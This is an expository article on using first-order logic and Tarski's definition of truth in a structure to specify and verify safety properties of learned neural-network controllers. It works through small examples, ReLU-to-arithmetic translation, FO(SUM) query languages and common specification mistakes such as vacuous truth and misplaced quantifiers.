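# First-order safety specifications for learned controllers, and what their truth in a structure certifies

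## What it means for a sentence to be true in a structure

A controller is a function from observed states to actions. For example, a thermostat turns a temperature into the command "heat on" or "heat off", and a car's cruise control turns a speed into a throttle setting. Engineers write many controllers by hand, but training produces a learned controller, which machine learning researchers also call a policy. During training, an optimisation procedure adjusts the numerical parameters of a function, usually a neural network, until its actions score well on examples or in simulation. The plant is the physical system that the controller acts on, and a description of the plant gives rules for how its state changes under each action. The controller and the plant run in a loop. The controller receives the current state and returns an action, then the plant moves to a new state, which the controller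 receives next.

A safety property is a requirement that something bad never happens, such as a car hitting an obstacle or a boiler passing 90 degrees. A controller can meet such a requirement without doing anything useful, as a car that stays parked does. But nobody can tell whether a neural network meets it by looking at a few million parameters, and testing covers only the situations that somebody thought to test. One response is to write the property as a sentence of first-order logic, the standard formal language built on "not", "and", "or", "for all" and "there is". A person or a program can then check whether the sentence is true in a mathematical structure that fixes the controller, the plant and the range of situations. What such a check can establish depends on the exact definition of "true in a structure", which goes back to the Polish logician Alfred Tarski (1901–1983).

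### Symbols, structures and sentences

A signature is the list of relation, function and constant symbols that a formal language may use, each with a fixed number of places. The example below needs only a one-place relation symbol, Unsafe, and a one-place function symbol, step. On their own, these symbols have no meaning, even though they look like English words.

A structure consists of a domain, which is a non-empty set of objects, and an interpretation of every symbol in the signature. The interpretation of a constant is an object in the domain, that of a one-place relation symbol is the set of objects it holds of, and that of a two-place relation symbol is a set of ordered pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) leaves out function symbols to keep the syntax simple, but we need them here because controllers are functions. A course handout from MIT OpenCourseWare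 interprets a function symbol as a set of tuples with the result in last place, so addition becomes the set containing (1, 1, 2), (1, 2, 3), (1, 3, 4) and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* states explicitly that the domain must be closed under the functions. If step sends some object in the domain to something outside it, there is no structure in which a sentence could be true or false.

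A machine with three possible states, a, b and c, can be described by a structure M with domain {a, b, c}. M interprets Unsafe as the set {c} and step as the function that sends a to b, b to a and c to c. Informally, step(x) is the state one tick after x, once the controller has chosen its action and the plant has responded.

A term stands for an object. It can be a variable such as x, a constant, or a function symbol applied to other terms, as in step(x) or step(step(x)). An atomic formula applies a relation symbol to terms, as in Unsafe(step(x)), or puts an equals sign between two terms. Larger formulas combine atomic ones using ¬ ("not"), ∧ ("and"), ∨ ("or"), ∀x ("for all x") and ∃x ("there is an x"). An occurrence of a variable is bound if it is within the scope of a quantifier for that variable, and free otherwise. A sentence is a formula with no free variables. The formula Unsafe(x)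 is not a sentence, because its truth in M depends on which state x stands for. The formula ∃x Unsafe(x) is a sentence, and it is true in M because c is unsafe.

### The satisfaction clauses

Truth is defined through satisfaction, a relation that also applies to formulas with free variables. Defining the truth of longer sentences from the truth of the shorter sentences in them doesn't work for quantifiers. The immediate part of ∀x Unsafe(x), for example, is Unsafe(x), which has no truth value. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics*, gave this reason for defining satisfaction first and then obtaining truth as a special case.

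A variable assignment s is a function that gives every variable an object of the domain. Given a structure and an assignment, every term has a value. The value of a variable x is s(x), the value of a constant is its interpretation, and the value of step(t) is what the function step returns for the value of t. The clauses for a structure M and an assignment s are as follows.

- **Atomic formulas.** s satisfies R(t₁, …, tₙ) exactly when the values of t₁, …, tₙ, in that order, form a tuple in the set that M assigns to R. s satisfies t₁ = t₂ exactly when both terms have the same value.
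- **Not.** s satisfies ¬θ exactly when s does not satisfy θ.
- **And.** s satisfies θ ∧ ψ exactly when s satisfies both θ and ψ.
- **Or.** s satisfies θ ∨ ψ exactly when s satisfies at least one of them.
- **For all.** s satisfies ∀x θ exactly when θ is satisfied by every assignment that agrees with s except possibly at x.
- **There is.** s satisfies ∃x θ exactly when θ is satisfied by at least one assignment that agrees with s except possibly at x.

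"If θ then ψ", written θ → ψ, is short for ¬θ ∨ ψ. It is false only when θ is true and ψ is false. It is therefore true whenever θ is false, which matters a good deal for safety sentences.

Two assignments in a structure M that agree on a formula's free variables either both satisfy the formula or both fail to. A sentence has no free variables, so either every assignment satisfies it, and it is true in M, or none does, and it is false in M. When a sentence φ is true in M, logicians write M ⊨ φ and call M a model of φ.

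### Three states, worked through

The safety sentence for the three-state machine is

∀x (¬Unsafe(x) → ¬Unsafe(step(x))),

or in words: for all x, if x is not unsafe then step(x) is not unsafe. It is a universal sentence, one whose quantifiers are all "for all" and stand at the front. Call it φ.

The outermost symbol is the quantifier, so we apply the clause for "for all" first and check the conditional for each of the three objects x might stand for. When x is a, Unsafe(x) is false by the atomic clause, since a is not in {c}, and so ¬Unsafe(x) is true by the clause for "not". The value of step(x) is b, which is not in {c} either, so ¬Unsafe(step(x)) is also true, and the conditional is true. The same reasoning applies when x is b, with a as the next state. When x is c, Unsafe(x) is true, so the first half of the conditional is false and the whole conditional is true, even though the machine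 stays in the unsafe state. The conditional is true in all three cases, so φ is true in M.

Now change a single entry, so that step sends b to c, and call the new structure N.

| x | Is x in Unsafe? | step(x) | Is step(x) in Unsafe? | Conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | no | b | no | true |
| b, in M | no | a | no | true |
| b, in N | no | c | yes | false |
| c | yes | c | yes | true |

In N, assigning b to x does not satisfy the conditional, so the clause for "for all" fails and φ is false. The row for a has not changed. A machine that starts in a does end up in c after two ticks in N, but φ is about single steps, and it is false because of the step from b.

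The same fact can be stated with an existential quantifier. The sentence ∃x (¬Unsafe(x) ∧ Unsafe(step(x))) is true in N, where the witness b is a safe state with an unsafe successor, and false in M, where no such state exists. Establishing that a universal sentence is true in a structure requires covering every object in the domain, because a single counterexample makes it false.

We can also make φ true again by keeping N as it is, with b going to c, and interpreting Unsafe as the empty set. Every conditional is then true, and so is φ, but the machine moves exactly as before. *Classical Logic* includes the general result as a theorem: whether a sentence is true in a structure depends only on the domain and on the interpretations of the symbols that occur in the sentence. The English meaning of "unsafe" therefore has no effect on whether φ is true.

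### From one interpreted language to any structure

Tarski first defined truth, in a 1933 paper in Polish, for individual languages and not yet for structures in general. All but one of these languages were fully interpreted, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions* explains: their symbols had fixed meanings and each sentence was simply true or false. The main example was a small language for talking about classes of individuals, and its only relation symbol stood for inclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006) gives his four clauses for this language, which cover inclusion, "not", "or" and "for all" and have the same form as the clauses above.

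Tarski also required any such definition to imply an equivalence for each sentence of the language, such as his example that the sentence "snow is white" is true if, and only if, snow is white. He required two languages, one containing the sentences to be judged and a richer one for stating the definition, because a language that can apply "true" to its own sentences gives rise to the liar paradox ("this sentence is not true"). In the example, φ belongs to the first language, and the satisfaction clauses belong to the second, which is ordinary mathematical English.

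Mathematicians, however, use one symbol for many things. The plus sign stands for one operation on the integers and another on the rotations of a wheel, and an axiom such as x + y = y + x is meant to apply to both. For years Tarski handled this indirectly by defining when a structure is a "model of" a sentence, and he avoided saying that the sentence is true in the structure. By the late 1940s logicians needed a direct definition. Tarski and Robert Vaught gave one in "Arithmetical extensions of relational systems", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Semantic Theory of Truth* dates to 1957 and other accounts date to 1956. Today's textbook definition descends from theirs.

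We need this later version for learned controllers because we write φ once and then check whether it is true in different cases: for M and for N, for a network before and after retraining, for the same car on a dry road and on a wet one. Truth relative to a structure is still ordinary truth. *Model Theory* explains that "φ is true in M" is only a paraphrase of "φ, when interpreted as in M, is true".

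### Truth in one structure and entailment by axioms

The symbol ⊨ also stands for a different relation, a double use that *Model Theory* calls a misfortune. A set of axioms T entails φ, written T ⊨ φ, when φ is true in every structure that satisfies all the axioms in T. In this use, the symbol has a set of sentences on its left instead of a structure.

The three-state machine shows the difference. Take as an axiom that unsafe states lead only to unsafe states:

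A1: ∀x (Unsafe(x) → Unsafe(step(x))).

A1 is true in M and also in N, because in both of them c goes to c. Since φ is false in N, A1 does not entail φ, although both are true in M. Now add a second axiom, that two steps always lead back to the start:

A2: ∀x (step(step(x)) = x).

Together, A1 and A2 entail φ. Suppose some state x is not unsafe but step(x) is. By A1, step(step(x)) is then unsafe too. By A2, step(step(x)) is x, so x is unsafe, which contradicts the supposition. The argument does not depend on the particular states a, b and c or on there being three of them, so it holds for any structure, finite or infinite, that satisfies both axioms. M satisfies both, but N does not satisfy A2, since two steps take b to c.

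Entailment is thus much more general than truth in one structure. It also has an advantage in first-order logic, where, by Kurt Gödel's completeness theorem of 1930, axioms entail a sentence exactly when the sentence can be formally proved from them. But someone has to find axioms that are strong enough and then show that the system satisfies them. This is often feasible for a hand-designed controller, because the designer had some law in mind. A trained network rarely satisfies any short list of known laws, but its developers have all its parameters, which determine one particular function. They can therefore put that function into a structure and check whether the safety sentence is true there. A positive result applies only to that structure, so a retrained network with slightly different parameters has to be checked again, as M did when one of its arrows moved.

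### What the definition leaves to others

Tarski's definition provides no general test for finding out which sentences are true. When critics complained of this, he called the observation "perfectly just" but did not consider it an objection, since many respectable notions in mathematics and theoretical physics also lack such a test. He also said that the definition implies nothing about when a person may assert that snow is white, only that whoever asserts this must be ready to assert that the sentence "snow is white" is true.

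This leaves two jobs open for a safety sentence. The first is to supply the interpretations. The clauses take the set {c} as given, and they work equally well if the car actually hits the wall in state b. Tarski left clarifying scientific terms to the sciences that use them, which here means engineers who know cars and walls. The second is to explain what ties a word like "unsafe" to one set of situations in the world rather than another, and philosophers still disagree about this.

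When the domain has only three objects, the clauses that define truth also give a procedure for checking a sentence by hand. But if the domain contains every distance between 0 and 100 metres, the clause for "for all" refers to infinitely many assignments. The sentence is still either true or false in that structure, but we can't find out which by checking every assignment. Whether another method can always decide it depends on the functions in the structure and the form of the sentence.

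## Turning a trained controller into a structure

Tarski's clauses take the domain and the interpretations as given. For a trained controller, the network's parameters and the engineers' description of the plant supply much of what is needed. We still have to choose a domain and decide what each symbol stands for. These steps are easiest to follow on a controller small enough to compute by hand.

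### The approach controller

A vehicle is closing on a fixed obstacle straight ahead of it. At every step the controller receives the distance d to the obstacle, in metres, and returns how many metres to move forward:

F(d) = ReLU(0.5d − 1) + ReLU(2d − 200)

ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, x). The vehicle moves exactly as far as the controller commands, so the next distance is d − F(d).

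F is a neural network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies its input by a weight, adds a bias, and applies ReLU. The hidden unit h₁ has weight 0.5 and bias −1, h₂ has weight 2 and bias −200, and the output is the sum of their values.

| d | 0.5d − 1 | h₁ | 2d − 200 | h₂ | F(d) | Next distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.5 | 0 | −198 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
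| 10 | 4 | 4 | −180 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 100 | 49 | 49 | 0 | 0 | 49 | 51 |

Within 2 metres of the obstacle, both units return 0 and the vehicle does not move. Between 2 and 100 metres, only h₁ is active, and the vehicle covers one metre less than half the remaining distance. Beyond 100 metres, h₂ is also active, and F(d) becomes 2.5d − 201.

The round numbers are for convenience. A real training run would produce weights like 0.49817, and usually many of them. But a unit like h₂ is realistic. If every training example lies below 100 metres, h₂ returns 0 on all of them, so small changes to its weight and bias don't change the output on any of them, and the usual training methods leave both unchanged.

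### The domain, the function symbol and the plant

The domain is usually the set of all real numbers, and the range of situations of interest goes into the sentence as a condition, such as 0 ≤ d ≤ 100. The distances from 0 to 100 metres cannot be the domain, because a domain must be closed under the functions, and 60 + 70 is outside that range. However, the real numbers include many objects that correspond to nothing on the road. For example, F is defined at a distance of −5 metres, where it returns 0.

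The signature then needs symbols for addition and order, and constants for the rational numbers. It usually also allows multiplying a variable by a rational constant, which doesn't extend what formulas can express, since y = 0.5d means y + y = d. Multiplying two variables together does extend it. The approach controller doesn't need this, but many plants do, such as a car whose braking distance grows with the square of its speed. Activation functions other than ReLU can need still more. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describe the sigmoid, a smooth S-shaped alternative to ReLU, by the equation y · (1 + e^z) = e^z, which uses both multiplication and the exponential function.

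The controller is represented by one more symbol, a one-place function symbol F, which the structure interprets as the function that the network computes. Retraining changes this interpretation but not the symbol, so a sentence containing F does not need to be rewritten. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, describes such a structure as the reals with their arithmetic, expanded by the function of a network N.

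Verification software has come to work the same way. VNN-LIB is a standard language for writing queries for verifiers, the programs that try to decide whether a sentence about a network is true. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) set out its new version in *VNN-LIB 2.0*. A query in this version declares a network only by a name and the type and shape of its inputs and outputs. The user supplies the file with the weights separately, and the same query works for any file that fits the declaration. Roy and colleagues chose this design so that nobody has to rewrite a query when a developer exports the model again with different internal names.

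The plant needs symbols too, which in the example are step and Unsafe. The structure interprets step as the function taking d to d − F(d), and Unsafe as the set of numbers d ≤ 0, where the vehicle has reached the obstacle. Here step is only a convenience, because we can write x − F(x) instead of step(x).

Realistic plants need a longer description. *Closing the Loop* (2026) defines a "neural feedback system" as a tuple of eleven items: the network, the dimension of the state, the dimension of the action, a set of initial states, a vector field for the plant's dynamics, a set of admissible perturbations, a matrix through which the network's output acts on the state, a time step, a time horizon, a goal set, and a set of unsafe states for each step. Most of these translate directly into relation and function symbols. The next-state function does not, because its value is a set of states, since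 a gust of wind can push the same vehicle to different places. A function symbol in Tarski's sense must have exactly one value for each argument. One can instead use a two-place relation symbol Next(x, x′), true when x′ is a possible successor of x, or make the perturbation an extra argument, step(x, e), and quantify over e.

### From network to formula, layer by layer

So far the network has been an interpretation, a function in the structure. Bollig shows how it can also be made part of the sentence, using linear real arithmetic. In this logic, variables range over the reals, and atomic formulas compare sums of rational constants and rational multiples of variables. Tarski's clauses define satisfaction, here for this one fixed structure.

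He then extends it to neural network logic (NNL) by adding one kind of atomic formula, N(x₁, …, xₘ) = (y₁, …, yₙ), where N is a neural network. An assignment satisfies this formula exactly when the network maps the values of the x's to those of the y's. Because the network is part of the formula, an NNL sentence is true or false as it stands, unlike a sentence with the symbol F, whose truth depends on what F stands for. Bollig remarks in a footnote that he could have used variables for networks and let the models supply the networks, and that he avoided this only to keep the notation light.

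One NNL sentence about the approach controller says that from any distance up to 100 metres the vehicle moves at most 50 metres in a step:

∀d ∀y (0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 ∧ F(d) = y → y ≤ 50)

Bollig's Proposition 3.1 gives an algorithm that translates every such sentence about ReLU networks into an equivalent sentence of linear real arithmetic that doesn't refer to a network. Bollig defines a ReLU network as a sequence of layers, each with a weight matrix, a bias vector and an activation function that is either ReLU or the identity. The algorithm translates one layer at a time.

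For a layer with the identity, the formula for each output is just the linear equation that defines it: y equals the bias plus the weighted sum of the inputs. For a ReLU layer, the formula needs an extra variable z for the value before ReLU and a case distinction. Either z ≤ 0 and the output is 0, or z > 0 and the output is z. The two hidden units of the approach controller become:

Unit₁(d, h₁): ∃z (z = 0.5d − 1 ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ h₁ = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h₁ = z)))

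Unit₂(d, h₂): ∃z (z = 2d − 200 ∧ ((z ≤ 0 ∧ h₂ = 0) ∨ (z > 0 ∧ h₂ = z)))

To join two layers, the translation introduces variables for the values that pass between them, puts an existential quantifier in front for each, and combines the formulas of the layers with "and". The output layer of the approach controller is the equation y = h₁ + h₂, so the whole network becomes:

Net(d, y): ∃h₁ ∃h₂ (Unit₁(d, h₁) ∧ Unit₂(d, h₂) ∧ y = h₁ + h₂)

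When d = 10, the only possible z in Unit₁ is 4, which is positive, so h₁ must be 4. The only possible z in Unit₂ is −180, so h₂ must be 0. Net(10, y) is therefore true when y is 4 and false for every other y, which agrees with the table. The same reasoning works for every d and, by induction on the number of layers, for every ReLU network.

Replacing F(d) = y by Net(d, y) completes the job for the 50-metre sentence:

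∀d ∀y (0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 ∧ Net(d, y) → y ≤ 50)

The sentence is equivalent to a universal one, even though Net contains existential quantifiers. Since Net is to the left of the arrow, "if there are intermediate values that fit, then y ≤ 50" means the same as "for all intermediate values, if they fit, then y ≤ 50", so all the quantifiers can move to the front as "for all". The plant can be included as well, because its rule is linear. The formula ∃y (Net(d, y) ∧ e + y = d) is true exactly when e is the next distance after d.

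The translation runs in polynomial time, so the formula stays of manageable size. This is less obvious than it sounds. Each ReLU unit is either on or off, so 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ conceivable on-off patterns, about 10⁹⁰, and a formula that listed them all would be useless. Bollig's formula has one small case distinction per unit instead. For the approach controller the full list is short, because only three of the four patterns can occur: h₂ on with h₁ off would require a distance that is over 100 metres and at most 2. Written out, Net(d, y) is equivalent to

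(d ≤ 2 ∧ y = 0) ∨ (2 < d ∧ d ≤ 100 ∧ y = 0.5d − 1) ∨ (100 < d ∧ y = 2.5d − 201).

For each new network, we can thus either keep the sentence fixed and change the structure, or keep the ordinary reals as the structure and write the network's weights into the sentence. The two approaches are equivalent, but the first is better for thinking about what a sentence means, and the second is the one that decision procedures for arithmetic can work on.

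### Quantifying over distances or over neurons

Tarski's definition does not require the domain to be the real numbers, though. A network is also a finite graph of units connected by weighted edges, and that graph can itself be a structure. *Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Standke and colleagues, 2024) compares the two designs. It uses the database theory term "query" for what a verification engineer would call a property.

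The black-box language is first-order logic over the reals with a function symbol F for the network. Its quantifiers range over numbers, and it gives access only to the network's inputs and outputs. It can express that F is robust around an input a, meaning that every input within ε of a has an output within δ of F(a). It can also define the smallest change to an input that would turn a refused loan into an approved one, or the derivative of F at a point. The linear fragment, which does not allow multiplying two variables, covers many of the properties that people verify in practice.

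Their white-box language is FO(SUM), first-order logic with summation. The domain is the set of neurons, including the input and output nodes, and weight functions assign real numbers to neurons and to pairs of neurons. The approach controller becomes a structure with a domain of four objects, in, h₁, h₂ and out:

| Symbol | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| E (edges) | (in, h₁), (in, h₂), (h₁, out), (h₂, out) |
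| w (weights) | 0.5 on (in, h₁), 2 on (in, h₂), 1 on the other two edges |
| b (biases) | −1 at h₁, −200 at h₂, 0 at out, undefined at in |

Quantifiers range over these four objects and never over distances. Real numbers appear only as values of terms, and a user can build such terms with arithmetic, with "if … then … else", and with sums over all neurons that satisfy a formula. A constant val holds an input value, and the following term computes the output of any network with one input and one hidden layer:

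b(out) + Σ w(x, out) · ReLU(w(in, x) · val + b(x)), summed over all x with E(in, x)

With val = 10 the sum has two parts, 4 from h₁ and 0 from h₂, and the result is 4, as before.

FO(SUM) is good for engineering questions about the network. One formula defines the neurons that are useless at a given input, where a neuron is useless if removing it changes the output by less than some ε. At 10 metres h₂ is useless and h₁ is not, since without h₁ the output drops from 4 to 0. The term −b(u)/w(in, u) gives the input at which a hidden neuron u switches on or off. For the approach controller, this is 1/0.5 = 2 for h₁ and 200/2 = 100 for h₂, the two inputs where the slope of F changes. Grohe also gives a term that counts a network's weights and biases. This controller has four weights and three biases.

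No black-box sentence can do that counting. Suppose a developer replaces h₁ with two identical units that each compute ReLU(0.25d − 0.5). The function F is unchanged, so every black-box sentence keeps its truth value, but the network now has six weights and four biases. Grohe and his co-authors call a query model-agnostic if it has the same answer for any two networks that compute the same function. All black-box queries are model-agnostic, but only some FO(SUM) queries are. Safety properties should be model-agnostic, because the number of neurons in a vehicle's controller doesn't change the harm a collision does.

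The main theorem of Grohe and colleagues makes FO(SUM) useful for safety, even though "for all distances" quantifies over infinitely many objects that are not in the structure's domain. The theorem covers ReLU networks with one output, a fixed number of inputs and a fixed depth, which is the number of hidden layers plus one. For every sentence of the linear black-box language, there is an FO(SUM) sentence that is true of the graph of any such network exactly when the black-box sentence is true of the network's function. FO(SUM) is close to SQL, the standard query language for databases, and Grohe and colleagues paraphrase their theorem as "SQL can verify neural networks."

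The 50-metre sentence shows why this is possible. F is a straight line between consecutive switching points, so its largest value between 0 and 100 metres occurs at one of the two ends or at a switching point. F therefore never exceeds 50 on this range exactly when F(0) ≤ 50, F(100) ≤ 50, and, for every hidden neuron u whose switching point lies in the range, F is at most 50 at that point. The quantifier now ranges over neurons, and every value of F comes from the evaluation term above. For the approach controller, the values to compare with 50 are 0 at d = 0, 0 at d = 2 and 49 at d = 100, so the sentence is true.

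The same idea works with more inputs and nested quantifiers, but the proof is much harder. FO(SUM) formulas first describe the linear pieces of the network's function. They then divide a space with one dimension for each variable of the black-box sentence into finitely many cells, using the boundaries of these pieces and of the linear conditions in the sentence. Each condition is either true at every point of a cell or false at every point, so a few neurons can represent infinitely many tuples of real numbers. The proof handles the quantifiers from the inside out. For "there is", it projects the selected cells down by one dimension, and it treats "for all" as "there is no … not". Once no dimensions are left, the sentence is true if the one remaining cell is selected.

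The restriction to a fixed depth is essential. FO(SUM) has no recursion, so evaluating a network requires one nested sum per layer. If the depth is unknown, no FO(SUM) sentence can express even F(0) = 0, and the only model-agnostic sentences are those that are true of all networks or of none. This is because an edge can be stretched into a long chain of neurons without changing the function, while an FO(SUM) sentence can only describe neighbourhoods of limited size. Grohe, Standke and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures*, added recursion so that queries can evaluate networks of any depth. But they proved that very simple black-box queries are NP-hard even for networks with a single input. A restricted version of their recursive language, whose queries always run in polynomial time, therefore cannot express all linear black-box queries unless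 P = NP.

In practice developers know how deep their networks are, so this limit matters less than the restriction to linear sentences. Whether the theorem extends to sentences that multiply variables is still open, and describing a plant with a squared speed term requires such sentences. Even with the theorem, FO(SUM) can express some model-agnostic properties that the black-box language cannot, such as whether the integral of F from 0 to 1 is zero. For a safety sentence about the approach controller, however, the two structures give the same answer.

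### What has been fixed by choice

The structure for the approach controller contains numbers without units, and developers often rescale a network's inputs before training. If the network had received the distance in hundreds of metres, x = d/100, the function ReLU(50x − 1) + ReLU(200x − 200) would produce the same behaviour. Anyone who put this function into the structure but still read its argument as metres would conclude that the vehicle moves 2,299 metres in one step when it is 10 metres away. *Vehicle* (2024) describes the general pattern, in which a program converts real-world quantities into network inputs with an embedding function e, applies the network f, and converts the result back with a function u. The symbol F should therefore stand for u(f(e(d))), not for f alone. The duration of a step also has to be specified, because moving 49 metres per step is about 176 km/h if a step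 lasts one second, but a walking pace if it lasts a minute.

Arithmetic is also a choice, and verification tools left it unstated for years. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), neither VNN-LIB nor ONNX, the file format for the networks, had a formal semantics at that time. Roy and colleagues have since given VNN-LIB one, based on what they call a network theory, which must specify the number types, the meaning of each arithmetic operation and comparison, and the function that a model file denotes. A user who wants exact real arithmetic must now declare the inputs and outputs to be of type "real", thereby acknowledging that the network will actually run on rounded numbers.

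Five choices, then, stand behind any statement that a sentence is true of the approach controller:

| What is fixed | Choice in the example | Another possible choice |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | all real numbers | the finitely many numbers that a chip can store |
| Network function | F, with the weights and biases given above | the function of a retrained or compressed network |
| Plant rule | the next distance is exactly d − F(d) | a relation that allows for slipping wheels or a moving obstacle |
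| Units | metres for distance and movement, one decision per step | rescaled inputs, or steps of a stated number of seconds |
| Arithmetic | exact | rounding after every operation |

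## Writing safety properties as sentences, and what cannot be written

After choosing a structure, engineers still have to turn "the vehicle must not hit the obstacle" into a sentence about F. Most properties that people verify for neural networks follow one of four patterns, and all four are universal sentences.

### Common patterns

The most common pattern puts a precondition P on the input and a postcondition Q on the output:

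∀x (P(x) → Q(F(x)))

The field's oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, applies this pattern to aircraft collision avoidance. From five measurements of another aircraft, including its distance and relative speed, a network selects one of five advisories: a weak or strong turn to the left or right, or "clear of conflict". The engineers who designed the software wrote nine properties for it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* describes Property 3 as forbidding "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and moving closer. "Directly ahead" becomes an interval of angles, so P is a list of numerical bounds.

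The basic safety sentence for the approach controller has the same form:

∀d (0 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 100 → d − F(d) ≥ 0)

In words, from any distance up to 100 metres, one step never takes the vehicle past the obstacle. The sentence is true because the vehicle stays where it is at distances up to 2 metres, and from there to 100 metres the next distance is 0.5d + 1, which is positive. The conclusion uses ≥, so it permits a next distance of 0, where the vehicle touches the obstacle. If we change only the conclusion, to d − F(d) > 0, the sentence becomes false, because a vehicle that starts at 0 stays at 0. If we also change the start of the precondition to 0 < d, the sentence is true again.

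Robustness around an input a means that nearby inputs produce nearly the same output:

∀x (|x − a| ≤ ε → |F(x) − F(a)| ≤ δ)

The absolute values stay within linear arithmetic, since |u| ≤ δ is short for −δ ≤ u ∧ u ≤ δ. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.5, the sentence is true of the approach controller at a = 10, where an error of one metre changes the movement by half a metre. It is false at a = 100, because F(100) is 49 and F(101) is 51.5. For a network that classifies inputs, the conclusion is instead that the class stays the same. Robustness alone doesn't make a vehicle safe, because a controller that moves it 50 metres whatever the distance is perfectly robust.

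Some inputs should make no difference at all. If the controller also received the obstacle's colour c, we would want

∀d ∀c ∀c′ (F(d, c) = F(d, c′)).

This sentence compares two runs of the same network, so a counterexample must be a pair of inputs. Bollig gives the example of a loan decision that must be the same for any two applicants who differ only in sensitive features such as gender. The first version of the VNN-LIB query language allowed only one network with one input. Users therefore merged two copies of the network into one file, so the file they verified was not the one deployed. In the new version by Roy and colleagues, a query can declare a second network and mark it as equal to the first.

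The last pattern is agreement between two networks:

∀x (P(x) → F(x) = G(x))

When developers replace a network with a smaller one, they need to show that the two agree on the relevant inputs. For example, deleting the unit h₂ from the approach controller F leaves G(d) = ReLU(0.5d − 1). F and G agree at every distance from 0 to 100 metres, so the basic safety sentence is also true of G.

The query a user enters into a verifier often looks different from the sentence on paper. A VNN-LIB query has no quantifiers, and the verifier checks whether some input meets all the listed conditions. To check the basic sentence, the user has to enter its negation, with the conditions 0 ≤ d, d ≤ 100 and d − F(d) < 0. The sentence is true exactly when no d meets all three. If the user forgets to negate the conclusion, the verifier looks for a safe step instead, and almost any controller has one.

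### True sentences that miss their purpose

A verifier compares the network with the sentence. It does not compare the sentence with what the engineers wanted. Suppose someone swaps the two bounds and writes

∀d (100 ≤ d ∧ d ≤ 0 → d − F(d) ≥ 0).

No number is both at least 100 and at most 0, so the conditional is true for every d, whatever F is. Logicians call such a sentence vacuously true. The mistake is easy to see here, but a query about an image may contain thousands of bounds, and one contradictory pair among them has the same effect.

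Hardware engineers ran into this problem long before anyone verified neural networks. According to *Bounded Loops* (2026), Beer and colleagues published an efficient way to detect it in 2001, Kupferman and Vardi gave a general definition in 2003, and commercial model checkers (programs that verify hardware and software designs) now include such a test as standard. The definition, which *LASA* (2025) quotes, is that a system satisfies a formula vacuously when the formula is true and some part of it does not affect its truth. The test replaces that part with "true" and then with "false" to see whether the result changes. If we replace the conclusion with "false", the swapped sentence is still true, but the basic sentence becomes false, for instance at d = 10.

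A precondition can also be satisfiable but never met in operation, as when a rule applies only at distances over 100 metres and the vehicle always starts at 80. *Synthesizing Behavioural Models of CPS Using Automata Learning and Statistical Machine Learning* (2026) describes a tool that, after every positive result, checks whether the system can reach any state that meets the precondition.

The order of the quantifiers is harder to get right. Suppose the vehicle should always keep some fixed margin m from the obstacle:

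∃m (m > 0 ∧ ∀d (0 < d ∧ d ≤ 100 → d − F(d) ≥ m))

This is false of the approach controller. A vehicle that starts a centimetre away stays a centimetre away, and one that starts a millimetre away stays there too, so no single margin works for all distances. Now put the quantifiers the other way round:

∀d (0 < d ∧ d ≤ 100 → ∃m (m > 0 ∧ d − F(d) ≥ m))

This is true, because m can now depend on d, but it means only that the next distance is positive. A good precaution is to replace the existential variable with a specific number before verifying, which makes the requirement unambiguous. With m = 0.5, for example, the requirement is false at d = 0.25.

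The basic sentence also has a fault, its bound of 100 metres. If the bound was chosen because the training examples ended there, it has nothing to do with where obstacles are. At 140 metres, h₁ is 69 and h₂ is 80, so the vehicle moves 149 metres and ends up 9 metres beyond the obstacle. Above 100 metres the next distance is 201 − 1.5d, so the sentence stays true if we raise the bound to 134 metres, but no further. Raising a bound until the sentence becomes false is a useful test because the engineers then have a specific question to answer, in this case whether the vehicle can ever be more than 134 metres from an obstacle when the controller takes over.

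We can also test the sentence on an obviously dangerous controller. The table uses R(d) = ReLU(3d), which moves three times the distance to the obstacle.

| Sentence | Approach controller F | Dangerous controller R |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sentence, 0 to 100 metres | true | false |
| Bounds swapped | true | true |
| One margin for all distances | false | false |
| A margin for each distance | true | false |
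| Basic sentence, 0 to 200 metres | false | false |

R exposes the swapped bounds, but neither the misplaced quantifier nor the short range. To catch those, we need specific cases.

*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such cases work for ordinary programs, not neural networks. It studied preconditions and postconditions that language models had written for Rust programs. The researchers deliberately damaged correct specifications, then tested them on three kinds of cases. Valid inputs with their correct outputs exposed 391 of 394 preconditions that had become too narrow. Invalid inputs exposed 46 of 62 preconditions that had become too broad, and known wrong outputs exposed 334 of 415 postconditions that had become too weak. For the approach controller, this means keeping three lists: distances that the precondition must admit, such as 140; distances that it must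 exclude, such as −5; and next distances that the postcondition must reject, such as −9.

The same experiment shows how often a verified specification is wrong. Of 7,081 program files that the verifier had accepted, only 42.3% passed all of Wang and colleagues' checks. Many of the rest failed only because an automatic proof of equivalence with a reference specification did not succeed, which does not show that they were wrong. But about a quarter of the accepted files had a demonstrated fault. The five models included GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick, which are far behind current ones, but newer models make similar mistakes. In one case from *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), GPT-5.3-Codex had to specify pairs of numbers without a common factor. It required only that the numbers not both be even, which allows 3 and 6.

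### Averages and probabilities

A better sentence would fix all these mistakes, but some requirements cannot be expressed by any sentence of first-order logic over the reals. Engineers often care about averages and probabilities, such as fewer than one collision in a million approaches, and these are integrals. If all distances from 0 to 100 metres are equally likely, the average movement of the approach controller is the area under F divided by 100. The region under F is a triangle with a base of 98 and a height of 49, so its area is 2,401 and the average is 24.01 metres.

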